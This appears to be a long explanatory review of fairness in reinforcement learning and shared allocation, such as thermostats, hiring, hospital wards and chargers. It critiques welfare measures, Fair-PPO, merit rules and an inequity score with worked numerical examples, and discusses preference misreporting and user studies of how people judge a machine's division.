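Their algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, keeps a list of what each person has received so far. For each possible action, it adds an estimate of what each person will receive in future, then chooses the action whose combined list has the highest welfare. In a simulated taxi service whose users were passengers on different routes, it achieved a higher Nash score than the methods they compared it with. One alternative, which served a single route for a while and then switched to the next, came close, but it did less well in a second test that involved collecting three kinds of resource that appeared in random places. Welfare Q-learning also took longer to learn as the number of users increased.

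The algorithm does not always find the best policy. Fan and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can reliably maximise the expected Nash score, or even get as close to the maximum as the designer likes. Sharing out a set of indivisible goods is already known to be this hard, and it is a special case of the problem in which the goods arrive one at a time. The welfare of expected returns is much easier to maximise, because a program can balance people's averages by tossing coins, whereas for actual results it has to find a combination of whole items that works.

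### Can expected welfare ensure fairness?

Siddique and colleagues take the opposite view from Fan and colleagues in their 2026 paper on adjusting a trained program. They state that expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" because welfare functions are nonlinear, and that a designer must maximise the welfare of expected returns instead.

The charger is a simple test of this claim. The table uses a Gini function, as they do, and gives a weight of 2/3 to the neighbour with fewer nights and 1/3 to the other.

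| Rule for ten nights | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Always Alice | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| One coin toss | 5 | 3.3 |
| Alternation | 5 | 5 |

The claim is correct if fairness means fair chances, since expected welfare scores tossing a coin no higher than always serving Alice. But if fairness means fair results, the claim is backwards, because expected welfare ranks alternation above a single coin toss, while the recommended objective scores the two equally.

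Their own method also maximises expected welfare. It rewards each action by how much it raises the welfare of everyone's totals so far, and the program maximises the average sum of these rewards over a whole run. That sum equals the welfare of the final totals, apart from a constant. Siddique and colleagues treat expected welfare as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns, but the two can differ whenever chance affects the totals.

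This doesn't undermine their finding that the method makes trained programs fairer. For the Gini function, expected welfare can never be higher than the welfare of expected returns, so raising the first also raises the lower bound on the second. The problem is their measure of success, which averages each user's returns over 100 test runs and then calculates the welfare of those averages. A program that gave everything to one user in half the runs and everything to the other in the rest would get a perfect score for fairness. Calculating the welfare of each run separately would show that it never treated both users well in the same run.

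## What if people have unequal claims, or the same person keeps losing?

Most welfare functions in this research are impartial between people, which makes sense only if everyone has an equal claim. Zimmer and colleagues explicitly assume that all users are identical and conclude that a system should treat them similarly. Weng makes the same assumption in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and Siddique and colleagues still required impartiality in their 2026 work on adjusting trained programs.

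The assumption that everyone has an equal claim is hard to defend if one occupant of a house has an illness that makes the cold dangerous, or if one household has six members and another has one. An impartial function gives returns of (20, 20, 10) and (10, 20, 20) the same score, whichever of the three people is ill. Researchers have tried to relax the assumption by taking account of people's merit, needs, how well off they were to begin with, or the groups they belong to.

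### Merit

Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2017), in an earlier paper also called *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, let a program favour one action over another only if the first is better in the long run. Their main example is a firm choosing whom to hire, so each action stands for a decision about an applicant or a group of applicants. Q*(s, a) is the return the firm can expect if it takes action a in state s and makes the best possible decisions afterwards. A fair program must, with high probability, follow this rule at every step:

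if Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b), then the chance of choosing a ≥ the chance of choosing b

The rule uses long-run value because some good decisions reduce reward in the short term. A firm that recruits from an unfamiliar group may lose productivity at first but end up with a stronger pool of applicants. A rule based on immediate reward would forbid the firm to favour that group.

This is a weak form of meritocracy, since the program must never favour a worse option but need not favour a better one. A firm could follow the rule and still hire from group A whenever A's applicants are better, but toss a coin whenever B's applicants are better. Jabbari and colleagues call this "conditional discrimination" and accept that their rule is only a minimum requirement.

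Reuel and Ma describe a more demanding rule, calibrated fairness, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires the chance of choosing a candidate to equal the probability that the candidate is the best. If one of two applicants has a 70 percent chance of being better, the firm should choose that applicant 70 percent of the time. If that applicant also has the higher expected value, the rule of Jabbari and colleagues would let the firm choose them anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of the time.

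### What merit costs in learning time

Following the merit rule does not worsen the performance of a program that already has the correct value of every action, because at least one best policy always satisfies the rule. The rule does worsen performance while the program is learning. Until the program has established which action is better, it must choose them all equally often, whereas many efficient learning methods favour actions that might turn out well.

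Jabbari and colleagues use a row of states to show how much this rule can slow a program down. In each state, one action moves the program a step to the right and the other sends it back to the start. Every state gives a reward of 0.5 except the last, where the reward may be either 0.5 or 1. Until the program reaches the last state, it has no evidence about whether moving right is better, so the rule makes it choose between the two actions with equal probability at every step. With ten states, it needs nine moves to the right in a row, which takes 1,022 steps on average. A program without the rule could reach the last state in nine. With 20 states, the average is about a million steps, compared with 19.

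They considered two ways of relaxing the rule. One lets the program choose a worse action slightly more often than a better one, but learning time still grows exponentially with the number of states. The other lets the program favour an action as long as it is not much worse than the alternatives, which removes this exponential growth. Their algorithm, Fair-E³, uses the second approach. It acts at random in each state until it has good estimates of what every action there is worth. It then rules out the actions clearly worse than the best one and plans with the rest.

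Fair-E³ still learns slowly when distant rewards matter. Its guaranteed learning time includes the factor k^(1/(1−γ)), where k is the number of actions and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With two actions, this factor is 1,024 when γ is 0.9 and about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. Jabbari and colleagues proved that some exponential growth of this kind is unavoidable under the relaxed rule.

They apply the rule during learning because a firm that ignored unfairness until its program was trained could badly mistreat the people who applied in the meantime. This is a good reason, especially for a system that never stops learning. But a rule that takes a million steps to learn something simple also harms people, because they have to live with poor decisions for much longer.

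A more basic problem is whose benefit counts as merit. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, point out that if the reward measures value to the company, a decision can satisfy the merit rule and still be unfair to the person it affects. They also doubt that a card company should check more transactions from one continent just because fraud is more common there.

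The thermostat shows the same problem. Suppose the reward is the number of comfortable people, so an hour at 64.5 degrees earns 2 (the sleeper and the worker) and an hour at 77 earns 1 (the relaxer). The merit rule allows the thermostat to stay at 64.5 forever but never to choose 77 more than half the time. This limit would apply even if the relaxer were ill, because the rule ranks settings by their total benefit and not by what anyone needs.

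### Need

A simple way to recognise greater need is to give some people more weight in the welfare function. Reuel and Ma describe a version called weighted proportional fairness, which maximises

Σ wᵢ log xᵢ

where xᵢ is each person's or group's share and wᵢ is its weight. When the total is fixed, the best shares are proportional to the weights. For the three households that share 90 litres of water, weights of 1, 2 and 6 therefore give the same result as proportional division: 10, 20 and 60 litres.

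The logarithm prevents the abrupt switch that happens when a designer adds fixed weights to a plain sum. If all three people have a weight of 1, the best policy gives the relaxer 10 comfortable hours out of 30 and the other two 20 each. Raising the relaxer's weight to 2 means spending half the time at 77 degrees, so everyone gets 15 comfortable hours. Raising it to 4 gives the relaxer 20 hours and the others 10 each.

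Generalised Gini functions have no obvious way to account for need, because their weights depend on a person's rank and not on who the person is. In *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, Yu, Siddique and Weng (2023) extended them to problems in which some users may be entitled to preferential treatment. They also developed a version of the deep Q-network for these problems, which adds information to the state and can learn both stochastic and deterministic policies.

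A designer can also divide each person's return by the size of their claim before comparing people. If the relaxer's claim is twice as large as anyone else's, maximin on these ratios gives the relaxer 20 hours and the others 10 each, so the hours are proportional to the claims. A weight of 2 in the logarithmic formula gave the relaxer only 15 hours, because it increases the relaxer's influence over the thermostat rather than setting the ratio of hours. The designer therefore needs to specify whether "twice the claim" means twice the weight or twice the hours.

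### People who start with different amounts

A weight applies until the designer removes it, even if the person's need has passed, whereas compensation for a worse starting position can end once the person has caught up. *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities* (Boehmer and Kreisel, 2026) studies this kind of compensation for indivisible items, such as places on a course or phone calls from a health worker.

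Most research on dividing such items looks for an allocation in which nobody envies anyone else, or in which any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's share. Boehmer and Kreisel add what each person had at the start. Person i has no complaint against person j if j receives nothing, or if there is some item that can be left out of j's share so that

bᵢ + uᵢ(i's items) ≥ bⱼ + uᵢ(j's remaining items)

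Here b is a person's starting level of wellbeing, and uᵢ is how much i would benefit from the items.

When people start at equal levels, an allocation that meets this condition always exists, and they can find one quickly by taking turns to pick. When they start at unequal levels, there may be none. In an example from Boehmer and Kreisel, Bob and Alice share four identical items. Bob starts at 1 and gains 3 from each item, while Alice starts at 10 and gains 10 from each. For each person, the table compares their own final level with how they would value the other's final level after leaving out one item.

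| Items for Bob and Alice | Bob's level, and Alice's as Bob sees it | Alice's level, and Bob's as Alice sees it | Who envies whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 13, no comparison | 10, 31 | Alice envies Bob |
| 3 and 1 | 10, 10 | 20, 21 | Alice envies Bob |
| 2 and 2 | 7, 13 | 30, 11 | Bob envies Alice |
| 1 and 3 | 4, 16 | 40, 1 | Bob envies Alice |
| 0 and 4 | 1, 19 | 50, no comparison | Bob envies Alice |

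Bob needs three items to reach Alice's starting level, but Alice judges those items by how much she would gain from them, so she thinks three is too many. Boehmer and Kreisel proved that even deciding whether an envy-free allocation exists is NP-complete, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely.

Their solution is a weaker condition that an allocation can always meet. Before Alice compares herself with Bob, she has to set aside the items that made up for his worse start. Those items are valued at what they are worth to the person who gains least from them, among those who started below her. In the example, she sets aside two of Bob's items, and the only acceptable division is three for Bob and one for Alice.

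A modified round robin always finds an acceptable allocation. At first, only the people with the lowest starting level pick. Each other person joins once everyone already picking has reached that person's starting level. Bob therefore picks three times, which raises his level from 1 to 10, and Alice takes the last item.

This rule can greatly reduce the total benefit if the worst-off person gains little from the items. If each item were worth 0.1 to Bob instead of 3, he would take all four and finish at 1.4, while Alice, who would gain 10 from each, would get nothing. This outcome satisfies the new condition because all four items count as compensation. Whether it is fair depends on why Bob gains so little, but a designer should at least look for something that would help him more.

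The conflict disappears when people who start lower gain at least as much from each item as people who start higher. Boehmer and Kreisel think this is the case for ARMMAN, an Indian charity that runs phone-based health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of personal calls each week. A call can make a big difference to a mother who has stopped engaging with the programme, but little to one who is already active. ARMMAN wants different demographic groups to end up equally engaged, not to receive the same number of calls. The method works only if the groups' starting levels are known and comparable, and ARMMAN can estimate their engagement from past data.

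### Fairness between groups

Researchers often compare groups instead of individuals, especially when the law forbids discrimination by sex, race or disability. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, adapt three such comparisons to decisions made over time:

- Demographic parity requires the average expected return to be the same in both groups.
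- Conditional statistical parity requires this only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as hospital patients with the same medical priority.
- Counterfactual fairness requires each person's expected return to stay the same if everyone's group membership were reversed.

Their algorithm, Fair-PPO, adds a penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training method that limits how much a policy can change in one update. For demographic parity, the penalty is

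α × |gap in past returns| + β × |gap in expected returns|

The first gap is between the groups' average returns in the latest run. The second is between the returns the program predicts for them from the current state onwards. The designer chooses α, β and an overall weight for the penalty.

The second term can discourage compensation. Suppose one group has received everything in the first half of a run, and the program is set to give the other group everything in the second. The final returns would be equal, but at the halfway point the expected future returns are as far apart as possible. The term would therefore penalise a plan that repairs the earlier inequality. A better penalty would add each group's past and expected future returns before comparing the groups.

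La Malfa and colleagues tested Fair-PPO in a simulated hospital that received 300 patients a day, some of whom had impaired mobility and needed an escort. Three learning programs assigned patients to wards, sent escorts and moved doctors between wards. The table compares Fair-PPO with ordinary PPO, FEN (Jiang and Lu, 2019) and SOTO (Zimmer and colleagues, 2021). The gap is the difference in rewards between patients with and without impairments.

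| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.25 | 105.7 | 6.98 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 |

The version of Fair-PPO with the smallest gap treated 35 percent fewer patients than PPO, and its gap was 22 percent smaller. SOTO treated about 3.5 times as many patients as that version of Fair-PPO, but its gap was 1.7 times as large. Many patients with impairments would probably prefer SOTO's hospital, because a small gap doesn't help patients who aren't treated.

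The number of patients treated may also depend heavily on the training run. PPO treated 106 patients a day in these results but 64 in the results for conditional statistical parity, while the figures for FEN and SOTO hardly changed. Every method in the table sent about half of the patients or more to the wrong ward. La Malfa and colleagues warn against basing policy directly on the results.

In their other test, simulated agents collected berries, and half of them could move only every second turn. Agents trained with the fairest versions of Fair-PPO spent more time ripening bushes, which mainly helped others, while those trained with the least fair versions ate more berries. FEN had the smallest gap between the groups, but its agents ate so many berries that the supply ran out, so average rewards were low.

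### Comparing several kinds of fairness

Equal group averages can hide large differences within a group. If two people in one group have returns of 0 and 30 and two in another have 15 each, both groups average 15, so demographic parity holds even though one person has nothing. *Fair DRL* (2025) penalises differences between the groups' whole distributions of returns, and applies this to planning treatment for high blood pressure. The penalty would apply in this example, but not if both groups had returns of 0 and 30.

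Cimpean and colleagues measure fairness between individuals as well as between groups. Their system, FAReL, records recent decisions, whom they affected and, where possible, whether they were right. It often can't record whether a decision was right because, for example, a firm never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed. FAReL then trains one network to produce many policies that balance performance and fairness differently, so that the people responsible can compare the achievable trade-offs before choosing.

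In a simulated firm that hired from the Belgian population, a program trained only for performance came close to satisfying every measure of fairness between men and women. It did worse on individual fairness, which means treating similar applicants similarly, and so did a program trained only to hire men and women at equal rates. The two measures of individual fairness also conflicted. One compared every pair of applicants by how likely the program was to hire them, while the other compared each applicant's result with those of the five most similar applicants.

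The trade-offs were larger in a simulation of card fraud, where the program had to choose which transactions to check while treating customers from two continents fairly. Small differences in performance came with large differences in some measures of group fairness. These results support offering a range of policies, because fairness to groups didn't guarantee fairness to individuals and the size of the trade-offs depended on the problem.

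The designer still has to choose how far back the record should go and which groups to compare. The choice of groups matters because a firm can be fair to men and women overall but unfair to foreign women.

### When a score doesn't show who loses

Group measures at least identify which group is behind. The coefficient of variation and Jain's index each summarize everyone's returns in a single number. Nguyen and colleagues object that such scores show how spread out the returns are, but not who is losing or whether the inequality affects many people slightly or a few people severely.

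They propose a measure called the Minimum Reallocation of Excess. It starts with a tolerance, τ (tau), around the average return x̄. Each person's excess is how far their return falls outside that range, in either direction:

eᵢ = max(0, |xᵢ − x̄| − τx̄)

If the average is 20 and the tolerance is 10 percent, returns between 18 and 22 have no excess, and returns of 15 and 25 each have an excess of 3. The inequity score, H, is then half the total distance between people's excesses and the average excess, ē:

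H = ½ × Σ |eᵢ − ē|

Nguyen and colleagues interpret H as the smallest amount that restores near-equality when moved from people with too much to people with too little.

Their training rule, the Equity-Lagrangian Dual update, maximises the total return while trying to keep the expected score below a limit, ε. It does this with a price on inequity, λ, which the program updates at regular intervals:

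new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (score − ε))

The step size, η (eta), controls how quickly λ changes. The score is H divided by the number of agents. If the limit is 1, the step size is 0.1 and the score is 3, λ rises by 0.2. When the score is below the limit, λ falls until it reaches zero, and the program then goes back to maximising the total return.

The penalty can differ between agents. An agent's penalty is λ times its own excess, divided by the number of agents outside the tolerated range, so agents within the range receive no penalty. For programs that learn centrally, the method can instead use a single score for the group, which does not identify individual agents.

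Nguyen and colleagues tested the rule on four agents that shared one server, using four learning methods: COMA, FEN, SOTO and WQMIX. COMA estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the group's result, and WQMIX learns a combined value for the team. The table shows results with and without the new rule.

| Method | Server use | Lowest share | Highest share | Inequity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
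| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.83 → 0.61 | 17.58 → 10.46 |
| FEN | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 10.90 → 7.43 |
| SOTO (Gini version) | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.85 | 22.87 → 17.90 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.11 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 9.08 |

For COMA, the inequity score fell by 40 percent and server use by only 3 percentage points. This is an improvement, but the result is still very unequal, with the least-served agent using the server 3 percent of the time and the most-served 61 percent. An equal split would have given each agent about 24 percent. With WQMIX, the new rule more than doubled server use but made it less equitable, halving the lowest share and greatly increasing the inequity score. Nguyen and colleagues see this change as a move to more productive learning.

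### Testing the measure by hand

The score does not measure what Nguyen and colleagues intended. Suppose the tolerance is zero and four people have returns of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The average is 1, and everyone is exactly 1 away from it. All the excesses are equal, so H is 0, the best possible score, even though two people have all the returns.

Moving 1 from a person with 2 to a person with 0 changes the returns to 0, 1, 1 and 2, which is more equal. The excesses are then 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, and H rises to 1. This contradicts the paper's proposition that the score can never be higher for a more equal distribution with the same total.

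With two people, the score is always 0, because both are the same distance from the average no matter how unequal they are. If Alice used a shared charger every night and Bob never did, H would be 0 and λ would never rise above 0, so the training rule would do nothing to help Bob.

H measures only how evenly people share the excess, not how much excess there is. It treats being far below the average the same as being far above it, so equal numbers of winners and losers can cancel out.

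Nguyen and colleagues use a different definition in the proof of a later proposition, where they count only returns above the average. The table compares the two versions with a simpler measure, half the sum of everyone's distances from the average. This is the amount that would have to be transferred to make everyone equal.

| Returns | H, both directions | H, above average only | Amount to move |
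|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0, 4, 4, 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The one-sided version ranks the first two rows correctly and no longer gives every pair of people a score of 0, but it ranks the last two rows incorrectly. Moving 1 from a person with 4 to the person with 0 makes the returns more equal, yet the score rises from 0.75 to 1. The later proposition does not rule this out, because it covers only transfers that leave the total excess unchanged, and this transfer reduces it from 3 to 2.

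It is not clear which version produced the job-scheduling scores. COMA's improvement doesn't depend on those scores, since the lowest share rose, the highest fell and the coefficient of variation dropped from 1.43 to 0.99. But a designer who used either version of H as the only test of fairness could reward a system for becoming less equal.

### Keeping track of names

H also ignores who receives which return, as do the measures it is meant to replace. If the people with returns of 0 and 2 swap places, H stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues propose a companion measure intended to distinguish cases where different people, but the same number of them, fall outside the tolerated range. It cannot do this either, because it always equals 1 minus the share of people outside the range.

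The individual excesses, before the formula combines them, show who loses. The per-agent penalty uses these separate values, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that two cases with the same H can affect different people. A designer could also show who loses by publishing how far each person is above or below the average, and still use the coefficient of variation as a summary.

Keeping track of who gets what matters most when a system runs for a long time. Suppose four housemates share a thermostat, and each month three of them get 20 comfortable hours and one gets none. If the same person loses every month, the totals after four months are 0, 80, 80 and 80. If they take turns losing, everyone has 60. A score calculated separately for each month, whether H or the coefficient of variation, is the same in both cases. The coefficient of variation of the four-month totals is 0.58 in the first case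 and 0 in the second. An anonymous score can therefore be used to detect that somebody keeps losing, as long as the system first adds up each person's returns over time.

Nguyen and colleagues compare everyone with the same average, which can miss losses when people have unequal claims. If households of one, two and six people each get 30 litres of water, nobody appears to lose, although the largest household gets 30 litres less than it would if the water were divided by household size.

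## Can satisfaction be measured and compared, and what do people themselves find fair?

A system that helps whoever is worst off has to identify that person. A shared thermostat, for example, would have to compare one occupant's discomfort with another's, and economists have argued for almost a century about whether such comparisons are possible.

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Lionel Robbins argued that we cannot test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. We can observe that someone prefers 77 degrees to 67, and perhaps what they would pay for the difference, but not how strongly they feel about it compared with a housemate. In a 1938 article, he retold the story of a Brahmin who told an official in India that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin but saw no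 scientific way to refute him. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but he considered this an ethical assumption rather than a finding.

John Harsanyi replied in 1955 that people make such comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes. If two people behave alike in every way we can observe, he thought we had no good reason to suppose that they differ in some hidden way. This is a sensible default for two housemates who both shiver at 62 degrees. It helps less when only one shivers, which is when housemates argue about the thermostat.

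Sen took a middle position in 1970. He pointed out that we do not need an exact measure of happiness to conclude that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than the other Romans lost. Suppose we know only that a degree matters between half and twice as much to the relaxer as to the sleeper. A change that brings the relaxer 6 degrees closer to their preference and takes the sleeper 2 degrees further from theirs is then an improvement, because the relaxer's 6 degrees count for at least 3 of the sleeper's. If the relaxer gains only 3 degrees, whether the change is an improvement depends on the exact ratio.

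### Who counts as worst off?

Designers usually avoid the problem by choosing one scale for everybody. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the scale they choose. Three people share a room at 66 degrees, and the thermostat can be set from 60 to 80. Each person's tolerance is how far the temperature can be from their preference before they feel uncomfortable. The last column rescales each person's satisfaction from 1, at their preferred temperature, to 0, at the available setting farthest from it.

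| Person | Wants | Own tolerance | Distance | Distance ÷ own tolerance | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60 | 6 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 71 | 3 | 5 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| Cal | 68 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.83 |

Ann is worst off by distance, Cal by distance relative to tolerance, and Ben on the rescaled measure, so a rule that always helps the worst-off person could make the room colder or warmer depending on the measure. A common tolerance of 2.5 degrees, as in FAIRO, would count Cal as satisfied and Ann and Ben as unsatisfied. Using each person's own tolerance would instead count Ann as satisfied and Ben and Cal as unsatisfied.

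Rescaling assumes that the difference between the best and worst settings matters equally to everyone. The scores also depend on settings that people may never use. If the designer extends the thermostat's range down to 50 degrees while the room stays at 66, Ben's score rises to 0.76 and Ann's stays at 0.70, so Ann becomes the worst off.

The predicted mean vote, the comfort scale that Elmalaki and Zhao and colleagues used, is calculated from room conditions and people's clothing and activity. Two people dressed alike and doing the same thing in the same room get the same score, even if one is cold. *A Comfort-Based Approach to Smart Heating and Air Conditioning* (2017) argues that models built on broad population statistics generally fail to represent individuals' preferences, and proposes a personalised model.

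*A personalized measure of thermal comfort for building controls* converts each user's votes into a probability that they are comfortable, and reports that personalised measures did better than standard ones on data from a field study. For every user, a probability of 0.7 means they would report being comfortable about seven times in ten. But one person may call a temperature "comfortable" when they love it and another when they can just put up with it, so Robbins's problem of comparing satisfaction between people remains.

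A designer can follow Sen and test a rule on several scales. If the same person is worst off on all of them, the choice of scale hardly matters. If the scales give different results, as they do for Ann, Ben and Cal, the occupants should at least know that the designer chose one and who benefits from that choice.

### Narrow tolerances and low expectations

Using people's own tolerances gives more influence to those who are hard to please. Suppose one housemate prefers 69 degrees and tolerates 5 degrees either way, while another prefers 74 and tolerates half a degree. Only settings from 73.5 to 74 satisfy both. The fussy housemate is then at most half a degree from their ideal, while the easygoing one is at least 4.5 degrees from theirs. If both tolerated 5 degrees, any setting from 69 to 74 would satisfy both, and they could choose the midpoint.

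Philosophers call this the problem of expensive tastes. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin imagined a man named Louis who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes in a society that aims to make everyone equally well off. The society would have to give him resources taken from others to restore his welfare. Dworkin concluded that people should get fair shares of resources and take responsibility for their own tastes. G. A. Cohen objected in 1989 that people do not choose all their tastes, and that someone who could not have avoided an expensive taste may deserve compensation.

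Cohen's distinction fits the thermostat well, because a thyroid condition can make a person sensitive to cold and nobody chooses to have one. But to apply it, a designer would have to know why each person's tolerance is narrow, which may mean asking about their health. Using the same tolerance for everyone avoids the question but treats an ill occupant as if they were merely fussy. A reasonable compromise is to use one tolerance by default and make exceptions for people who are willing to give a reason.

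People can also appear satisfied because they have learned to expect little. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster compared such adaptive preferences to those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Sen often cited a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, who were a notably deprived group. A program that allocated medical care by these answers would have favored the widowers.

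A learning thermostat could make this worse. If a tenant asks for 72 degrees all winter, always gets 66 and then stops asking, the program may lower its estimate of her preferred temperature to 66 and record her as satisfied. Zhao and Elmalaki suggest that FinA's measure of harm could vary over time with people's perception of satisfaction, because people often settle for what is good enough. On that measure, the tenant's recorded harm would fall because she had given up.

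Some people really do adapt to a cool house, however. They dress for it and get used to it, and a tenant who has done so may be comfortable at 66°F. Her requests alone can't show whether she has adapted or given up. A minimum temperature based on health would protect her either way, because it doesn't depend on what she says she wants.

### Who gains by exaggerating?

Even people who know exactly what they want may misreport it. When the thermostat averages requests of 62, 67 and 77, it settles at 68.7, which is 8.3 degrees too cold for the relaxer. If the relaxer asks for 90 instead, the average rises to 73, which is only 4 degrees too cold. Asking for 102 would raise it to exactly 77.

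Limiting the range of requests doesn't make people request what they really want. Suppose the thermostat accepts only requests from 60 to 80. The sleeper asks for 60 and the relaxer for 80. The worker, who wants 67, asks for 61 to bring the average to 67. Nobody can now get a better result by changing their request, but none of the three has asked for the temperature they want.

The median rule reaches the same temperature without anyone lying. It sorts the requests and takes the middle one, which is 67. The result stays at 67 if the relaxer asks for 90 or the sleeper asks for 50. Either of them can change it only by asking for a temperature on the other side of the worker's request, which moves the setting further from what they want. Hervé Moulin's *On Strategy-Proofness and Single Peakedness* (1980) shows that no one gains by lying under the median rule whenever preferences are single-peaked,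 meaning that each person has one favourite setting and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction.

Moulin also worked out which other rules have this property, among those that ask people only for their favourite setting. If a rule treats everyone alike and never picks a setting that everybody would want to move in the same direction, it must take the median of the real requests and some fixed extra ones, with one fewer extra request than there are people. For example, if three people ask for 62, 67 and 77, and both extra requests are fixed at 72, the median is 72. A designer could use this to keep a house warmer for someone who is ill, and nobody would gain by lying.

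The median rule is hard to manipulate because it ignores how far the losers' preferences are from the chosen setting, but this is also its drawback. The relaxer would be 10 degrees too cold at 67, and the setting would stay at 67 even if they wanted 100. If two of three people always agree, the third never gets their way.

In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) found some evidence that people do misreport. They studied 55 people in 20 groups who used Spliddit, a website that divides rent, chores, goods or credit with algorithms from economics. Some participants answered strategically to get what they wanted, though this didn't always work because they couldn't predict what others would enter. Others distorted their answers to help someone else or avoid competing with them. Moulin's result assumes that people care only about their own outcome, so it doesn't cover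 a housemate who asks for 65 out of kindness.

### When complaints earn compensation

The median rule also assumes that each decision is independent of the others. If a system remembers who was dissatisfied and makes it up to them in later decisions, a person can benefit later from a false report now.

Suppose one housemate wants 62 degrees and another wants 77, and each hour goes to whoever has fewer satisfied hours on record. If both are honest, they get 15 hours each out of 30. If the second reports only half of their satisfied hours, the system evens out the records by giving the second 20 hours and the first 10. If both underreport by half, they get 15 hours each again, but the records contain only half of the actual satisfied hours, so the designer can't tell how well the system works.

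People can also misreport their preferences when everybody wants the same temperature. If everybody wants 62 degrees at night, someone can claim to want 77. If the system stays at 62, they sleep well and also earn a claim to more influence the next evening. If it grants the request, they will be too hot.

One remedy is to measure people instead of asking them. Elmalaki suggests that a system could infer thermal satisfaction from skin temperature. Skin temperature would be harder to fake than a vote, but a sensor can't detect how much the cold bothers someone, and occupants may dislike the monitoring more than the temperature.

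Another way to discourage lying is to ration complaints. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many decisions can remove most of the gain from lying. In a simple version, each person can call 10 of the next 30 hours important. Anyone who uses a claim on an hour they don't care about has one fewer for the hours they do. This works best when people feel strongly about the same number of hours. Someone with a chronic illness may feel strongly about far more than 10, and would need a larger allowance.

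Designers can also ask people about each other. When Spliddit divides credit for a group project, each member rates only the others, so nobody can affect their own share. Housemates can judge who did the washing-up but are poor judges of how cold somebody else feels. Charging people for the inconvenience they cause would make exaggeration expensive, but it would also make warmth easier to get for people with more money.

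For a small household, rationing seems the most practical of these. It needs no sensors or payments, and the occupants can see how many claims each has left.

### How people judge a machine's division

None of this settles what people would accept as fair, and research on shared heating has relied heavily on simulation. Shin, Yus and colleagues (2017) present *Exploring fairness in participatory thermal comfort control in smart buildings* as the first study of fairness in systems where occupants help set the temperature. They adapted a definition of fairness from scheduling and used simulated scenarios to compare their method with the mean, the median and majority rule. Ma (2023) also used simulation to compare rules for shared offices. Majority rule gave the best individual comfort, while a fairness rule and a hybrid rule made comfort most equal.

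Most of the studies with real people involve games. In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, Claure, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 232 people to play a cooperative version of Tetris in pairs. Each player controlled half of the falling blocks in some pairs, while in others one randomly chosen player controlled 90 percent. An algorithm always allocated the blocks, but the researchers told some pairs that a person was doing it and others that an AI system was. The table shows average ratings.

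| Share of blocks | Fairness of the division (1–5) | Fairness of the process (1–5) | Closeness to partner (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.57 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

Players with few blocks thought the division less fair and felt more distant from their partner, even though the partner had done nothing to cause the division. Players with 90 percent of the blocks rated the division about as fair as players with equal shares did. A designer who surveys only the people a system favours, or looks only at the average rating, could therefore miss the problem.

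People's ratings of fairness did not differ significantly depending on whether they believed a human or an AI was in charge. Claure and colleagues suggest that this may be because the players shared a goal, and recommend testing a competitive setting. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024) describes one in which a person and a robot compete at Space Invaders while another robot helps one of them for longer than the other.

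Teams with unequal shares also scored higher, with an average of 896 points against 548. For teams that believed an AI was allocating the blocks, the estimated advantage was 194 points with a standard error of 175. That is compatible with no advantage, although the published table marks it as highly significant.

Claure and colleagues had also asked about fairness in their earlier Tetris experiment, which gave extra turns to whoever seemed more skilled. Fairness ratings did not differ significantly whether each player was guaranteed at least 25, 33 or 50 percent of the turns. Some players thought the stronger partner deserved more turns. One said that favouring the better player "makes sense but was why it felt unfair." When the minimum was 25 percent, weaker players rated the fairness of their own share 3.97 out of 7, while stronger players rated theirs 4.82. The researchers found this gap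 only in an additional analysis.

The experiment that assigned unequal shares at random also made them much more extreme, so the difference between the two experiments' results could come from people accepting inequality when there is a reason for it, or from the size of the gap. Neither experiment gave anyone a greater need for turns, so they can't show whether people want a machine to take need into account.

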